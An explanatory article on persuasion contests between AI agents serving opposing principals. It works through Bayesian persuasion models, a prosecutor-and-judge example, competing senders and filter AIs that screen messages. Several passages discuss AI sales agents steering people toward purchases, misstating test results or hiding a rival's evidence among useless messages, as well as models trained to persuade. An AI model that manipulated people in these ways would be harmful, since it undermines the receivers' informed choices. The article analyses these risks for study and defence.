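# Persuasion contests between AI agents that serve opposing principals

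## What is a persuasion contest between AI agents?

In a persuasion contest between AI agents, one party's AI system designs the messages that reach a person on the other side, and that person's own AI system screens or answers them. The subject belongs partly to AI safety, which includes the study of what happens when capable AI systems act for people whose interests conflict. It also belongs to the economics of information, where theorists have built mathematical models of persuaders and their audiences for decades.

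A company that makes home batteries might give an AI agent the job of selling them. The agent chooses which households to write to, which test results to quote and when to offer a free assessment. One household belongs to a woman whose own AI assistant reads her mail before she does. The assistant deletes some messages, moves others to the top, answers a few itself, and notes on one that the promised saving is based on last year's electricity price. She reads what is left and decides whether to buy.

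The company and the householder are the principals, the people or organisations that an AI agent acts for. The company's agent is a persuader AI, the householder's assistant is a filter AI, and the householder herself is the receiver. Both AIs are loyal, or "intent-aligned" in the AI safety literature, meaning that each tries to do what its own principal wants.

The outcome can be disappointing even if both AIs work properly. If every seller pays for an AI to persuade and every household pays for one to filter, sales may be the same as if nobody had used either. Or the company's bigger budget may give its AI an advantage, so that people buy batteries they have no use for. But the householder may also learn more about batteries than she could have on her own.

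### Where the question comes from

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They say these institutions have served people tolerably well because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, that need weakens, and competition drives out whoever holds back from using AI. They argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this. In their discussion of culture, they imagine AI so widespread that most individuals become "a resource to be wielded in cultural battles" that they struggle to follow. They infer these outcomes from incentives, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in this and a similar gradual scenario.

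The same problem came up in an earlier exchange on an online AI alignment forum, about a plan to separate deliberation, in which people work out what they want, from competition. Loyal AIs would compete on people's behalf while people took their time to think. Persuasion undermines this separation because people deliberate largely by talking to one another, and anyone who talks can also mislead or play on fears. The person who proposed the plan conceded that intent alignment did not solve this. A commenter added that once AIs carry out what their principals intend, those intentions become a target, because changing a person's mind redirects their AI.

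### The model

Much of the theory of such contests builds on the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In this model, one sender supplies information to one receiver, with no filter between them, and the receiver updates a belief and then acts.

The state is the fact the receiver wants to know, such as whether a battery would pay for itself at her house. Her prior is the probability she gives it before any message arrives, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. She uses Bayes' rule to get from prior to posterior, weighing how likely the message was in each state. A signal, in the technical sense used here, is a rule that sets the probability of sending each message in each state. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) gives the order of moves as follows.

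1. The sender chooses a signal.
2. The receiver sees which signal he chose.
3. Chance settles the state, in line with the prior.
4. The signal produces a message, with the probabilities laid down for that state.
5. The receiver sees the message, updates her belief and acts.

The first two steps commit the sender to a rule that the receiver knows. Once the facts are in, he cannot change the rule or misreport the message. The receiver therefore knows exactly how the sender has slanted his evidence and allows for it.

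### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow begin with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts when her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5 (at exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts). The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result.

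Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, and the prosecutor gets no convictions. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would give him 30 convictions, but he can get more.

Let the investigation have two possible results, g (points to guilt) and i (points to innocence). The prosecutor wants every guilty defendant to produce a g, since this makes g more frequent and more convincing at the same time. He still has to choose the probability x that an innocent defendant produces a g as well. When the judge sees a g, her posterior is

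0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

which stays at 0.5 or above as long as x is at most 3/7. The prosecutor goes right up to that limit. Out of 100 defendants, 60 now produce a g: all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge convicts those 60 and acquits the remaining 40, every one of whom is innocent.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 cases | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
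|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's best | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The judge is right 70% of the time, as often as with no evidence, but out of every 100 defendants she now convicts 30 innocent people instead of letting 30 guilty ones go. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions and that only 30 of the 100 are guilty, but she still can do no better than convict when the result is g.

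### Reading the best signal off a graph

A little algebra finds the best signal in the trial, but Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a geometric method that covers more complicated cases. The method uses a graph with the receiver's belief, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and the sender's expected payoff when the receiver acts on that belief on the vertical axis. This curve is the sender's value function. The prosecutor's value function is a single step, equal to 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more, so it is 0 at the prior of 0.3.

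A signal can leave the judge with one of two beliefs. The sender's average payoff is then the height, at the prior, of the straight line between the two matching points on the graph. The prosecutor's best line runs from belief 0, where he gets 0, to belief 0.5, where he gets 1. At the prior of 0.3, the line's height is 0.6, the same 60% conviction rate as before.

Repeating this for every possible prior traces out a lid over the value function, which is the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upward) that never dips below it. In the trial, the lid's height is twice the belief up to 0.5 and stays at 1 after that. Economists call constructing this lid concavification. A sender gains from persuasion exactly when the lid lies above the value function at the prior. If the value function is already concave, he does best to reveal nothing, and if it is convex (bending upward), he does best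 to reveal everything. The prosecutor gains because bad news doesn't hurt him, since the judge would have acquitted without it.

The method is older than its use in persuasion. Kamenica recounts that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it in the 1960s for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that American negotiating tactics might reveal facts about the country's arsenal.

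### What a persuader can and cannot move

The straight lines work because the posteriors of a receiver who updates correctly must average to her prior, a requirement called Bayes plausibility. In the trial, her posterior is 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in 60%, which averages to her prior of 0.3 (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). No sender can shift that average. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so for any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is a signal that produces it.

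So a persuader cannot make a correct Bayesian more convinced of guilt on average, but he can change what she does. She convicts when her belief in guilt reaches 0.5, and he can make it reach 0.5 as often as the fixed average allows. With the same numbers, the battery company sells to 60 households in 100 although only 30 would save money, and each buyer correctly believes that her chance of saving is one in two. A persuader may have more influence than this if receivers make errors in updating, and less if he faces rival senders.

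The Blackwell order, named after the statistician David Blackwell, ranks signals by how informative they are, regardless of anyone's preferences. Signal A is more informative than signal B if one can produce B by garbling A, which means adding noise to it or discarding part of it. The prosecutor's investigation is a garbling of the fully revealing one because it amounts to taking the true answer and relabeling innocent defendants as g with probability 3/7. A receiver who updates correctly never decides worse with the more informative of two signals, but she may not decide better. For example, the prosecutor's investigation is more informative than none but doesn't improve the judge's accuracy. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked because neither is a garbling of the other.

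*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) tests how far the judge's flat 70% extends beyond a case with one defendant and one question. An AI is the sender and a human is the receiver. The human guesses whether each fact on a list is true, answering yes or no, and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI knows the facts and scores a point whenever the human guesses yes. If the facts are independent, the AI can in effect run a separate trial on each, and the human gains nothing over guessing from the prior.

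If the facts are connected, a message about one may reveal something about another, and the human can score higher than she would from the prior alone. But under any signal that is optimal for the AI, she covers at most half the distance between her score from the prior and a perfect score. If she would have been right 70% of the time, she could reach at most 85%. Her new score can never exceed 1.5 times her score from the prior. Yachbes and Tardos also construct an example with six connected facts in which this ratio is 39/31, a gain of about a quarter, so the highest possible ratio is somewhere between 39/31 and 1.5.

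The proof relies on a conflict of interest over every fact whose answer is no, where a guess gives a point to either the human or the AI, but never both. The AI can always secure a fairly high score by presenting two lists of answers, the true one and a decoy drawn at random from the prior, without revealing which is which. The points it secures this way limit the human's score.

### Is a deployed model a commitment?

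All of this depends on commitment, which is a strong assumption for ordinary salesmen. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with cases in which an institution binds the persuader. The Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires American prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and they willingly disclose evidence against him. Drug companies must register the design of a trial before they enrol patients. A software maker that offers a limited free trial lets the customer see both the test and its result.

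In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat the release of an AI model as another such case. The developer fixes the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds) before deploying it, so the rule by which it answers is set before any particular customer uses it. Their example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs. Each AI favours good treatments, other things being equal, but also leans toward the drugs of the company that built or sponsored it.

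I would not push the likeness too far.

The model requires the receiver to know the sender's rule, so Collina and colleagues assume a user who knows how every AI will converse. A householder doesn't know how often a sales agent leaves out a failed test. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the receiver instead learns the rule over repeated rounds, and signals designed for a fully informed receiver then work less well for the sender. A filter AI that has seen thousands of the agent's messages could presumably learn the rule faster than someone who buys only one battery.

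Fixed weights also bind the company less than they appear to, because it can rewrite the agent's instructions overnight, give it different documents to quote, or swap in a newer model. And the prosecutor has to report what his investigation found, whereas a language model can misstate a test result. Economists call a message cheap talk if it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and nobody can check it, and they use different models for it. The trial is still a useful benchmark in those cases, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can commit does at least as well as in any other communication game. If the judge updates correctly, this prosecutor can't get a conviction rate above 60% by any means of communication.

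*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tested how well current AI systems choose signals. Language models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o argued for contested claims, and the study measured how far the receiver moved toward the sender's side. Stronger models moved the receiver further, and a small model improved markedly after training that rewarded it for successful persuasion. But the receiver was also a small language model, and the 45 human participants only judged from transcripts whether its changes of position looked reasonable. The experiment is evidence that models can be trained in this kind of persuasion, but only weak evidence of how well it would work on people.

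### Telling the three results apart

To measure a contest's effect on the householder, we compare accuracy and tilt with their values when similar people decide similar questions without either AI. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right given the facts, or the average value of the decisions to her if some mistakes are worse than others. Tilt is the share of decisions that favour the better-resourced principal, minus the share that would favour him if receivers knew all the facts.

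Receivers are better informed if their accuracy rises above the baseline. They are neutralised if accuracy and tilt both stay near their baselines while the principals spend money and attention on the contest. They are steered if the AIs leave the tilt above both zero and its baseline.

The trial shows why measuring accuracy alone is not enough. The judge's accuracy stays at 70%, so a study that recorded only accuracy would report that she was neutralised. But she goes from convicting no one to convicting 60 defendants in 100, when the facts warrant 30. If the prosecutor is the better-resourced party, the tilt moves from minus 30 points to plus 30, and she has been steered. Checking her beliefs against the facts would not reveal this, since half of the defendants she thinks are 50% likely to be guilty are in fact guilty. Receivers can also be better informed and steered at once. For example,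 when facts are connected, a human can gain accuracy from an AI that still gets them to guess yes more often than the truth supports.

The choice of baseline matters a good deal. Yachbes and Tardos compare the receiver with someone who acts on the prior alone, which suits a theorem. But a real householder without AI has neighbours, product reviews and perhaps a human salesman, and if the AIs displace those sources, a comparison with the prior alone will overstate the AIs' benefit. An experiment could avoid this by randomly assigning people to decide with their usual sources, with a persuader AI added, or with both a persuader and a filter added, on questions whose answers the experimenters know. On political questions with no agreed answer, experimenters can't measure accuracy or tilt, only which way opinions moved.

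## When does rivalry between persuaders force the truth out?

The prosecutor in the trial example was the only persuader. Real courts also have a defense lawyer, and a householder thinking about a battery can hear from several sellers. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) extends the Bayesian persuasion model to cases like these.

In this model, several senders choose signals at the same time. They all have the same information about the state, and signals cost nothing. The receiver sees which signals they chose and learns the results before she acts. An equilibrium is a set of signals in which no sender could do better by changing only his own.

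### The trial with a defence lawyer

Suppose a defence lawyer wants an acquittal whether or not the defendant is guilty. If he were the only lawyer, he would order no investigation, because the judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and without further evidence she acquits everybody.

The prosecutor's best investigation implicates 60 of every 100 defendants. Half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The defence lawyer can then order a further test on the 60, designed to confirm the guilt of just one. The judge convicts that defendant. Only 29 of the other 59 are guilty, so their probability of guilt is now slightly below one half and she acquits them all, which reduces convictions from 60 to 1.

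The prosecutor can reply with a test that clears one innocent defendant. That leaves 58 in the doubtful group, 29 of them guilty, and the judge convicts the whole group again. The defence lawyer then confirms the guilt of one more. Each reply takes one person out of the doubtful group, and the lawyers have no reason to stop until the group is empty. Because they choose their signals simultaneously, they only imagine these moves, and the one equilibrium is full revelation.

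The judge now convicts the 30 guilty defendants and nobody else. Her accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, and the tilt toward the prosecutor falls from 30 points to zero, even though neither lawyer was trying to inform her.

### Why no doubtful belief survives

Gentzkow and Kamenica's general argument uses the value function and its concavification, the "lid" from the one-sender model. It has four steps.

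1. A sender can add to what his rivals reveal, but he can't subtract from it. Whatever he does, the receiver still has their results.
2. A sender who can choose any signal at all, including one that depends on his rivals' results, can bring about any outcome that is more informative than what the rivals reveal without him.
3. Take any posterior that the receiver might end up with. If some sender's lid lies above his value function at that belief, he would gain by revealing more whenever she reaches it, and by step 2 he can. So no equilibrium contains that belief.
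4. If instead every sender's lid touches his value function at every posterior, the senders can all choose the same signal. None of them can remove information, since the others supply it too, and none gains by adding any.

With two or more senders, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when each sender's value function equals its concavification at every posterior in the outcome. To find the equilibria, one identifies the beliefs where this equality holds for each sender separately, then keeps those common to all senders.

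The prosecutor's lid touches his value function at 0 and at every belief from 0.5 up. The defence lawyer's value function is 0 below 0.5 and −1 from 0.5 up. His lid is flat up to 0.5 and then slopes down to −1 at a belief of 1, so it touches his value function at every belief below 0.5 and at 1. The only beliefs at which both lids touch their value functions are 0 and 1, the beliefs of a judge who knows the truth.

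Step 4 implies that full revelation is always an equilibrium when there are at least two senders, even if they all dislike it, because no sender can undo it alone. Gentzkow and Kamenica find this unappealing as a prediction. They point out that every sender likes a less informative equilibrium at least as well as a more informative one, so the least informative equilibrium may be the better prediction.

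If that guess is right, a second prosecutor would not help the judge. The second prosecutor has the same set of beliefs as the first, so the investigation that convicts 60 defendants remains an equilibrium. The effect of adding a persuader depends on whether the persuaders want different things.

### Rivals stay quiet about what they agree on

Most commercial rivals have some interests in common. In one of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two firms sell competing products at fixed prices. Either both products are bad, both are good, or only firm 2's is good. The firms have opposing interests in whether the consumer thinks firm 2's product is better, so she learns whether it is. But both firms would rather she believed that both products are good than that both are bad, so the equilibrium can leave her unsure which of these is true. By the same logic, rival battery makers would tell the householder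 whose battery is better without settling whether she needs one.

A variant of the trial shows how much information can stay hidden when persuaders share an interest. The defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the judge has to decide whether the CIA got the confession legally or by torture. The lawyers still disagree about the verdict, but neither wants terrorist organisations to learn about the CIA's methods. Let c be the weight they both give to this concern.

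- If c is below 4, the judge learns the truth.
- If c is between 4 and 25, her posterior can be anything except the beliefs within 1/√c of one half.
- If c is above 25, the lawyers reveal nothing.

At c = 16, for example, she can end up with a belief of 0.25 or 0.75, and in the least informative equilibrium she is right only 75% of the time.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that the set of equilibrium outcomes never becomes less informative when senders stop colluding, when more senders join, or when their interests move further apart. The receiver may still not gain, because signals about different questions may be impossible to rank by informativeness. In their counterexample, she faces a major question and a minor one worth a hundredth as much to her. Two senders with identical aims benefit only if she gets the major question right and takes a middle option on the minor one. A single sender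 would reveal the major answer, but two senders can reveal only the minor one in equilibrium. Neither can take back what the other has revealed, and neither would gain by adding the major answer, because she no longer takes the middle option once she knows the minor answer. She ends up about half as well off as with one sender.

### What the result depends on

Step 2 is the demanding one because, to answer a rival, a sender must be able to aim his own test at the cases the rival left in doubt, as the defence lawyer did when he tested only the 60 defendants in the doubtful group. A setting is "Blackwell-connected" if every sender can do this, bringing about any feasible outcome more informative than what the others reveal. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, describes a more general analysis in which being Blackwell-connected is necessary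 and sufficient for competition never to reduce information, whatever the senders want. A sales agent comes close to meeting this condition if it can read a competitor's pitch and order a test of the claim in it, but not if it has only its own company's data.

Lobbyists on opposite sides of a climate bill usually can't aim their evidence this way, because each side commissions separate reports from its own experts. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2022) study senders with strictly opposed interests whose tests are independent of one another once the state is given. They find that the receiver usually still learns the truth. Any sender can reveal everything, so in a zero-sum contest each must get exactly what full revelation would give him. If the receiver were still in doubt, some of her possible beliefs would favour one sender over the other, and at least one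 sender could use very strong evidence to make her more likely to hold beliefs that favour him. A version of the result holds even if each lobbyist has only one kind of study and can choose only how many times to repeat it. But when the available studies are very limited, adding an opponent can leave the receiver with less information.

Strict opposition forces the truth out only if the senders also care how uncertain the receiver is. Suppose the judge orders the defendant to pay $1,000 for each percentage point of her belief in his guilt. Her posteriors must average 30%, so the expected payment is $30,000 whatever evidence the lawyers produce. Neither lawyer gains from revealing anything, so silence is an equilibrium. The value functions in this example are straight lines. Ravindran and Cui prove that the senders fully reveal the state in every equilibrium if and only if their value functions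 are "globally nonlinear", which rules out a straight line between any two states. With only two states, it is enough that some sender isn't indifferent to what the receiver learns. With many states and few possible actions, the receiver may not learn the state in full but will generally learn enough to choose the right action.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the receiver knows every signal and can take in all the evidence without effort. A sender therefore can't hide a rival's result among useless messages, which is one of the easier tactics for a persuader AI. They also assume that producing evidence takes no resources, so a sender with greater resources can't use them to produce more evidence than a rival.

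Fei Li and Peter Norman have studied senders who move one after another, and Ravindran and Cui find that taking turns guarantees full revelation for a narrower range of preferences than moving simultaneously. In the trial, though, the order makes no difference. Whoever goes first leaves no doubtful group, because he knows that his opponent would split it to the opponent's advantage. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, credit Li and Norman with a broader finding, that Gentzkow and Kamenica's result fails if any one of its assumptions does. One assumption is that senders don't pick their signals at random. If a rival does, a lawyer can't predict which investigation the rival will run, so he can't aim a test at the rival's doubtful cases.

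### Facts that the persuaders already hold

In an older approach, the persuaders start out with the facts rather than designing investigations. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts took this approach in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, they found conditions on the persuaders' preferences under which every equilibrium reveals everything. For example, two opposing lawyers might both have the complete file and be able to withhold documents but not forge them. If the file proves guilt, the prosecutor produces the proof, and if it proves innocence, the defence lawyer does.

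Gentzkow and Kamenica's model also allows senders to withhold results. Each sender sees his result in private and sends a message about it, and every result has some message that only a sender with that result could send. They show that the equilibrium outcomes are the same as if the receiver saw the results directly. Both models therefore rely on evidence that the receiver can verify. Neither covers a sales agent that invents a test result, unless the householder's filter AI can check the claim against the laboratory's record.

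### Many AIs, each partly on the user's side

Doctors and householders seldom have two advisers with exactly opposite aims. Collina and colleagues consider a user who can consult several AIs, each of which is misaligned with her in a different way. They replace strict opposition with a condition on the whole group of AIs:

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε for every action a and state y

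Here u is the user's utility, a score between 0 and 1 for each action in each state, and U₁ to Uₖ are the utilities of the k AIs or their developers. The weights w₁ to wₖ are at least zero and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error allowed. The condition is that the user's utility equals some weighted average of the AIs' utilities, apart from a constant shift and an error of at most ε. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the AIs' utilities. No single AI's utility has to be close to the user's, and nobody needs to know the weights.

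Their example of the doctor and the drug companies shows how biases can cancel. Suppose two drugs each have their own maker. Each maker's AI values good treatment as the doctor does, but gets a bonus b if she prescribes that maker's drug. The average of the two AIs' utilities is the value of the treatment plus b/2, whichever drug she picks. Since the constant b/2 doesn't affect her choice, the condition holds with no error.

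The biases no longer cancel exactly if prescribing nothing is sometimes the best treatment. Both AIs prefer some prescription to none, so the average overrates each drug by b/2 compared with no drug, and ε can't be smaller than b/4. The rival battery makers posed the same problem. Removing it requires someone in the market who gains when the doctor prescribes nothing, such as an insurer.

Collina and colleagues prove three main results. One covers a user who talks to all the AIs, in a setting where a perfectly aligned AI could tell her the best action. In every equilibrium, her expected utility is at most 2ε below what the perfectly aligned AI would give her. The proof is short:

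1. Imagine that one developer switches to an honest rule that tells her the best action. She follows the advice whoever gives it, so the result is the same no matter which developer switches.
2. In equilibrium, no developer gains by switching.
3. The weighted average of the developers' utilities therefore doesn't rise with the switch either.
4. That average is the user's own utility plus a constant, give or take ε. So the switch could improve her position by at most 2ε, and she must already be nearly as well off as honest advice would make her.

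Another theorem covers a less calculating user, who honestly tells each AI in every round how good she thinks each action is. At the end she tends to choose the better-looking actions but doesn't always choose the best one. She too ends up close to the best attainable result, as long as her information and the AIs' information are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The guarantee is very weak in practice, though, because with two possible actions, the theorem's bound puts her estimation error below 0.1 with 90% probability only after about 60 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations may do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

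In the remaining theorem, the user evaluates all the AIs and then deals only with the one that serves her best. The 2ε guarantee holds without any assumption about how much an aligned AI could teach her. If she were doing worse than the guarantee, any developer could win her over by switching to the aligned rule, and the condition on the group ensures that at least one would want to.

These results are lower bounds on how well the user does, whereas the factor of 1.5 that Yachbes and Tardos derived for a single misaligned AI is an upper bound. Yachbes and Tardos also show that weak connections between the facts to be guessed help the user only a little. If every combination of answers is at least 90% as likely as it would be under independence, the user gains at most 0.1 points per fact. They leave open what happens when their guessing game includes several AIs.

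Consulting several biased AIs and pooling their reports isn't enough to get the truth. Collina and colleagues show this with another trial, in which two thirds of defendants are guilty and each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer's investigation clears all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. After pooling what both lawyers report, the judge acquits everyone the investigation cleared and is right two times in three, no more often than if she had convicted everybody. The lawyers' utilities add up exactly to hers, so the condition on the group holds, but neither lawyer reacts to the other. Today's sales agents may have the same problem if their developers tune them against customers and not against competing agents.

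### Does the condition hold for current models?

Collina and colleagues ran three tests of whether a mix of AIs comes closer to a person than the best single AI does.

For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, a language model told to answer like an everyday person with common sense stood in for the human and scored 1,000 scenarios. Another model rephrased those instructions in 100 ways, and the researchers treated each version as a separate, slightly misaligned AI. The best weighted mix of the 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single version. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the target was the average rating from real viewers, and the best mix reduced the error by 71%. The weights mattered for the film ratings, where a plain average did worse than the best single AI.

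The OpinionQA test used individual Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys and answers from nine language models. For this test, the researchers did not require the weights to add up to 1. Their theory permits this, but the error terms in some results become larger. The best mix of models weighted this way matched individual respondents more closely than the best single model did, across survey topics.

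This is encouraging but indirect evidence. The ε in the theorems is the worst error over all actions and states, whereas the tests measured average error. A mix can do well on average and still be far off on a question where all the developers share a bias. The 100 versions in the main ETHICS test were also rewordings of the instructions that defined the "human", but the researchers got similar results when they repeated the test with more varied characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst.

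The condition could also hold by luck, if every developer aims at the user's utility and errs in a random direction. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many models are enough for the errors to average out. With ten actions and ten states, 415 independent models are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough, but the market has only a handful of leading developers, and they train on much the same data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

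The researchers also computed equilibria for small markets of up to six AIs, in which the user picks one AI to deal with. Her utility was never below the theoretical floor and was often well above it. In most cases, adding a second AI raised her utility significantly. But the players were tables of utilities, not language models talking to people.

All three theorems rest on strong assumptions about the user. She must form correct beliefs from what the AIs tell her, and in two of the theorems she must also know how each AI will converse and make the best possible use of it. The theorems also let one user represent all users, which assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Collina and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that equilibria of such games are hard to compute even in simpler settings, so real developers may not find them.

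### Choosing one sender instead of hearing them all

Gradwohl and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion in a model where the receiver gets less information. She sees which signals the senders have chosen, but then hears from only one of them. In their example, a policy is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and a policymaker can consult one of two experts. Each expert probably wants the policy adopted even if it is harmful, but has a small chance of sharing the policymaker's aim. If that chance is 10%, her accuracy is as follows.

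| Whom the policymaker hears | How often she is right |
|---|---|
| The only expert available | 55% |
| Both experts, in one possible equilibrium | 59.5% |
| One expert, chosen after comparing their signals | 100% |

When the decision-maker hears both experts, biased experts can recommend adoption every time, and she learns something only if one of the two is unbiased. When she has to choose which one to hear, an expert with an uninformative signal can lose her attention to his rival. The rival can imitate the signal and add some truth in the cases where his own interest matches hers. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that when she has to choose, every equilibrium gives her all the information she needs, as long as there is some chance, however small, that an expert is unbiased. If there is no such chance, the experts can recommend adoption every time, and she is right only half the time.

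In the criminal trial, the judge could safely hear both lawyers because they wanted opposite verdicts. These two experts mostly want the same thing and are rivals because they compete to be heard. A filter AI could run such a competition for the householder by comparing the sellers' agents on past cases and letting only the most informative one through. Before choosing, it would need to know how each agent behaves, and the agents would have to keep behaving that way afterwards.

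The agents' principals may not want to commit to how their agents will signal. Gradwohl and colleagues give the example of two lobbyists and a regulator considering restrictions on electronic cigarettes. If the lobbyists commit to their signals and the regulator picks one, each lobbyist gets the decision he wants 40% of the time. If neither can commit, both can stay uninformative, and each gets his way 50% of the time. So although a lone persuader gains from commitment, competing persuaders may do better without it. A company that can rewrite its sales agent's instructions overnight has not committed to how the agent will signal.

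## What can an AI that filters messages do for the person it serves?

When a householder faces only one seller, or several who agree on what she most needs to know, competition between persuaders does little for her, and any protection has to come from her own filter AI. The filter can block, rank or annotate messages, or answer them with its own evidence.

Blocking and ranking only remove information, so in the models' terms they garble the seller's signal. An annotation keeps the message intact and adds information about it, such as a warning that its figures are out of date. If the filter AI answers the message, it becomes a sender too. If a loyal AI could test the battery and choose tests that address whatever the seller left in doubt, it would tell the buyer the truth. More often it can only offer an opinion, which she weighs against the seller's.

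### Why discarding evidence can help

Blocking messages may help even a judge who reasons well if the prosecutor knows the filter's rule in advance, because the rule affects which investigation he orders. Once he has reported a result, deleting it can't improve the judge's decision.

Suppose a filter AI reads the prosecutor's results before the judge does. It knows how he designed the investigation, and it passes on a result only if the result raises the probability of guilt to at least 0.9. The prosecutor's old investigation, in which a g raised the judge's belief to 0.5, now gets him no convictions. To get a g past the filter, he has to cut the probability that an innocent defendant produces one from 3/7 to 1/21, which raises the judge's posterior to 0.9.

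Out of 100 defendants, all 30 of the guilty and about 3.3 of the innocent now get a g. The judge convicts about 33 instead of 60. Her accuracy rises from 70% to about 97%, and the tilt toward the prosecutor (the conviction rate minus the share who are guilty) falls from 30 percentage points to about 3.

The filter must also hold back i results. If it passed those on and blocked only weak evidence of guilt, the judge would infer that silence meant a g result. She would put the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convict, and the prosecutor could go back to his old investigation.

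A standard of 0.9 is useful only if evidence that strong exists. Suppose the best forensic test implicates every guilty defendant but also 7.5 of the 70 innocent ones, so a g can't raise the judge's belief in guilt above 0.8. An honest investigator who ran this test and reported the results would give her 92.5% accuracy. With the filter set at 0.9, she would see none of his results, acquit everybody and be right only 70% of the time.

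The next table shows her accuracy when the prosecutor is again out for convictions.

| Filter's standard | Evidence can be conclusive | Evidence reaches at most 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 70% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.9 | 96.7% | 70% |

Setting the standard slightly too low reduces the benefit by about four points here, while setting it slightly too high eliminates the benefit entirely. A filter AI that doesn't know how good honest evidence can get should therefore lean toward the lower standard. The same problem would arise with a new battery maker that has an excellent product but only one year of test data.

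### Who keeps to the standard?

The judge would find it hard to apply the standard herself. If a result put the probability of guilt at 0.8, she would do better to convict, and a prosecutor who expected her to abandon the standard would go back to offering results that put it at 0.5. An AI that follows a fixed rule can apply the standard for her, provided she can't ask it what it has deleted.

Commitment matters less if the filter's preferences differ from those of the person it serves. *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) studies intermediaries between a sender and a receiver. These mediators have no information of their own and can only garble what reaches them. Each chooses its rule after seeing the rules chosen before it, so none commits before the sender does.

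With one mediator, the sender's best payoff still comes from drawing straight lines between points on his value function. However, he can use a line only if the line between the same two beliefs on the mediator's graph never passes below the mediator's curve. Otherwise, the mediator would gain by garbling. This restriction can only reduce the sender's options, so one mediator never helps him.

Applied to the trial, the condition implies that a filter AI that copies the judge's preferences and decides case by case doesn't protect her if she already reasons correctly. A mediator with exactly her preferences never gains by garbling, because more information never hurts her. It therefore passes everything on, and the prosecutor gets his 60 convictions.

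A mediator that is more cautious than the judge does protect her, by making her verdicts more accurate. Suppose it regards convicting an innocent person as nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. It would then rather see everyone acquitted than pass on a g that puts the probability of guilt below 0.9, so the prosecutor has to supply the same investigation as under the fixed standard.

A numerical example from Arieli and colleagues has the same pattern. At a prior of 0.5, a sender with no mediator would leave the receiver with a belief of 0.2 or 0.8. A particular mediator forces him to leave her with a belief of 0.14 or 0.8, which is more informative, and the mediator never has to garble anything. But if the prior is slightly below 0.3, the same mediator leads him to reveal nothing, although he would have revealed something without it.

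Adding a second mediator can lead the first to pass on information it would otherwise have removed. In another example, the prior is one half and the sender wants the receiver to learn the truth. The first mediator alone would blur the evidence and leave the receiver with a belief of 0.25 or 1. But the second gains nothing from a belief of 0.25, so it would blur the evidence further and eliminate the first's gain. The first therefore passes everything on. If a householder's mail provider screens her messages before her own assistant does, she can't predict the filters' joint effect by testing each one alone.

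Justified distrust can also raise the standard of evidence. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) describes a head of state who commissions a central bank report to attract investment from a firm. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm invests heavily only if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4. If the bank is fully independent, the leader orders a vague report that, half the time, raises the firm's estimate to exactly 3/4. The firm's expected profit is then 1/4, the same as without a report.

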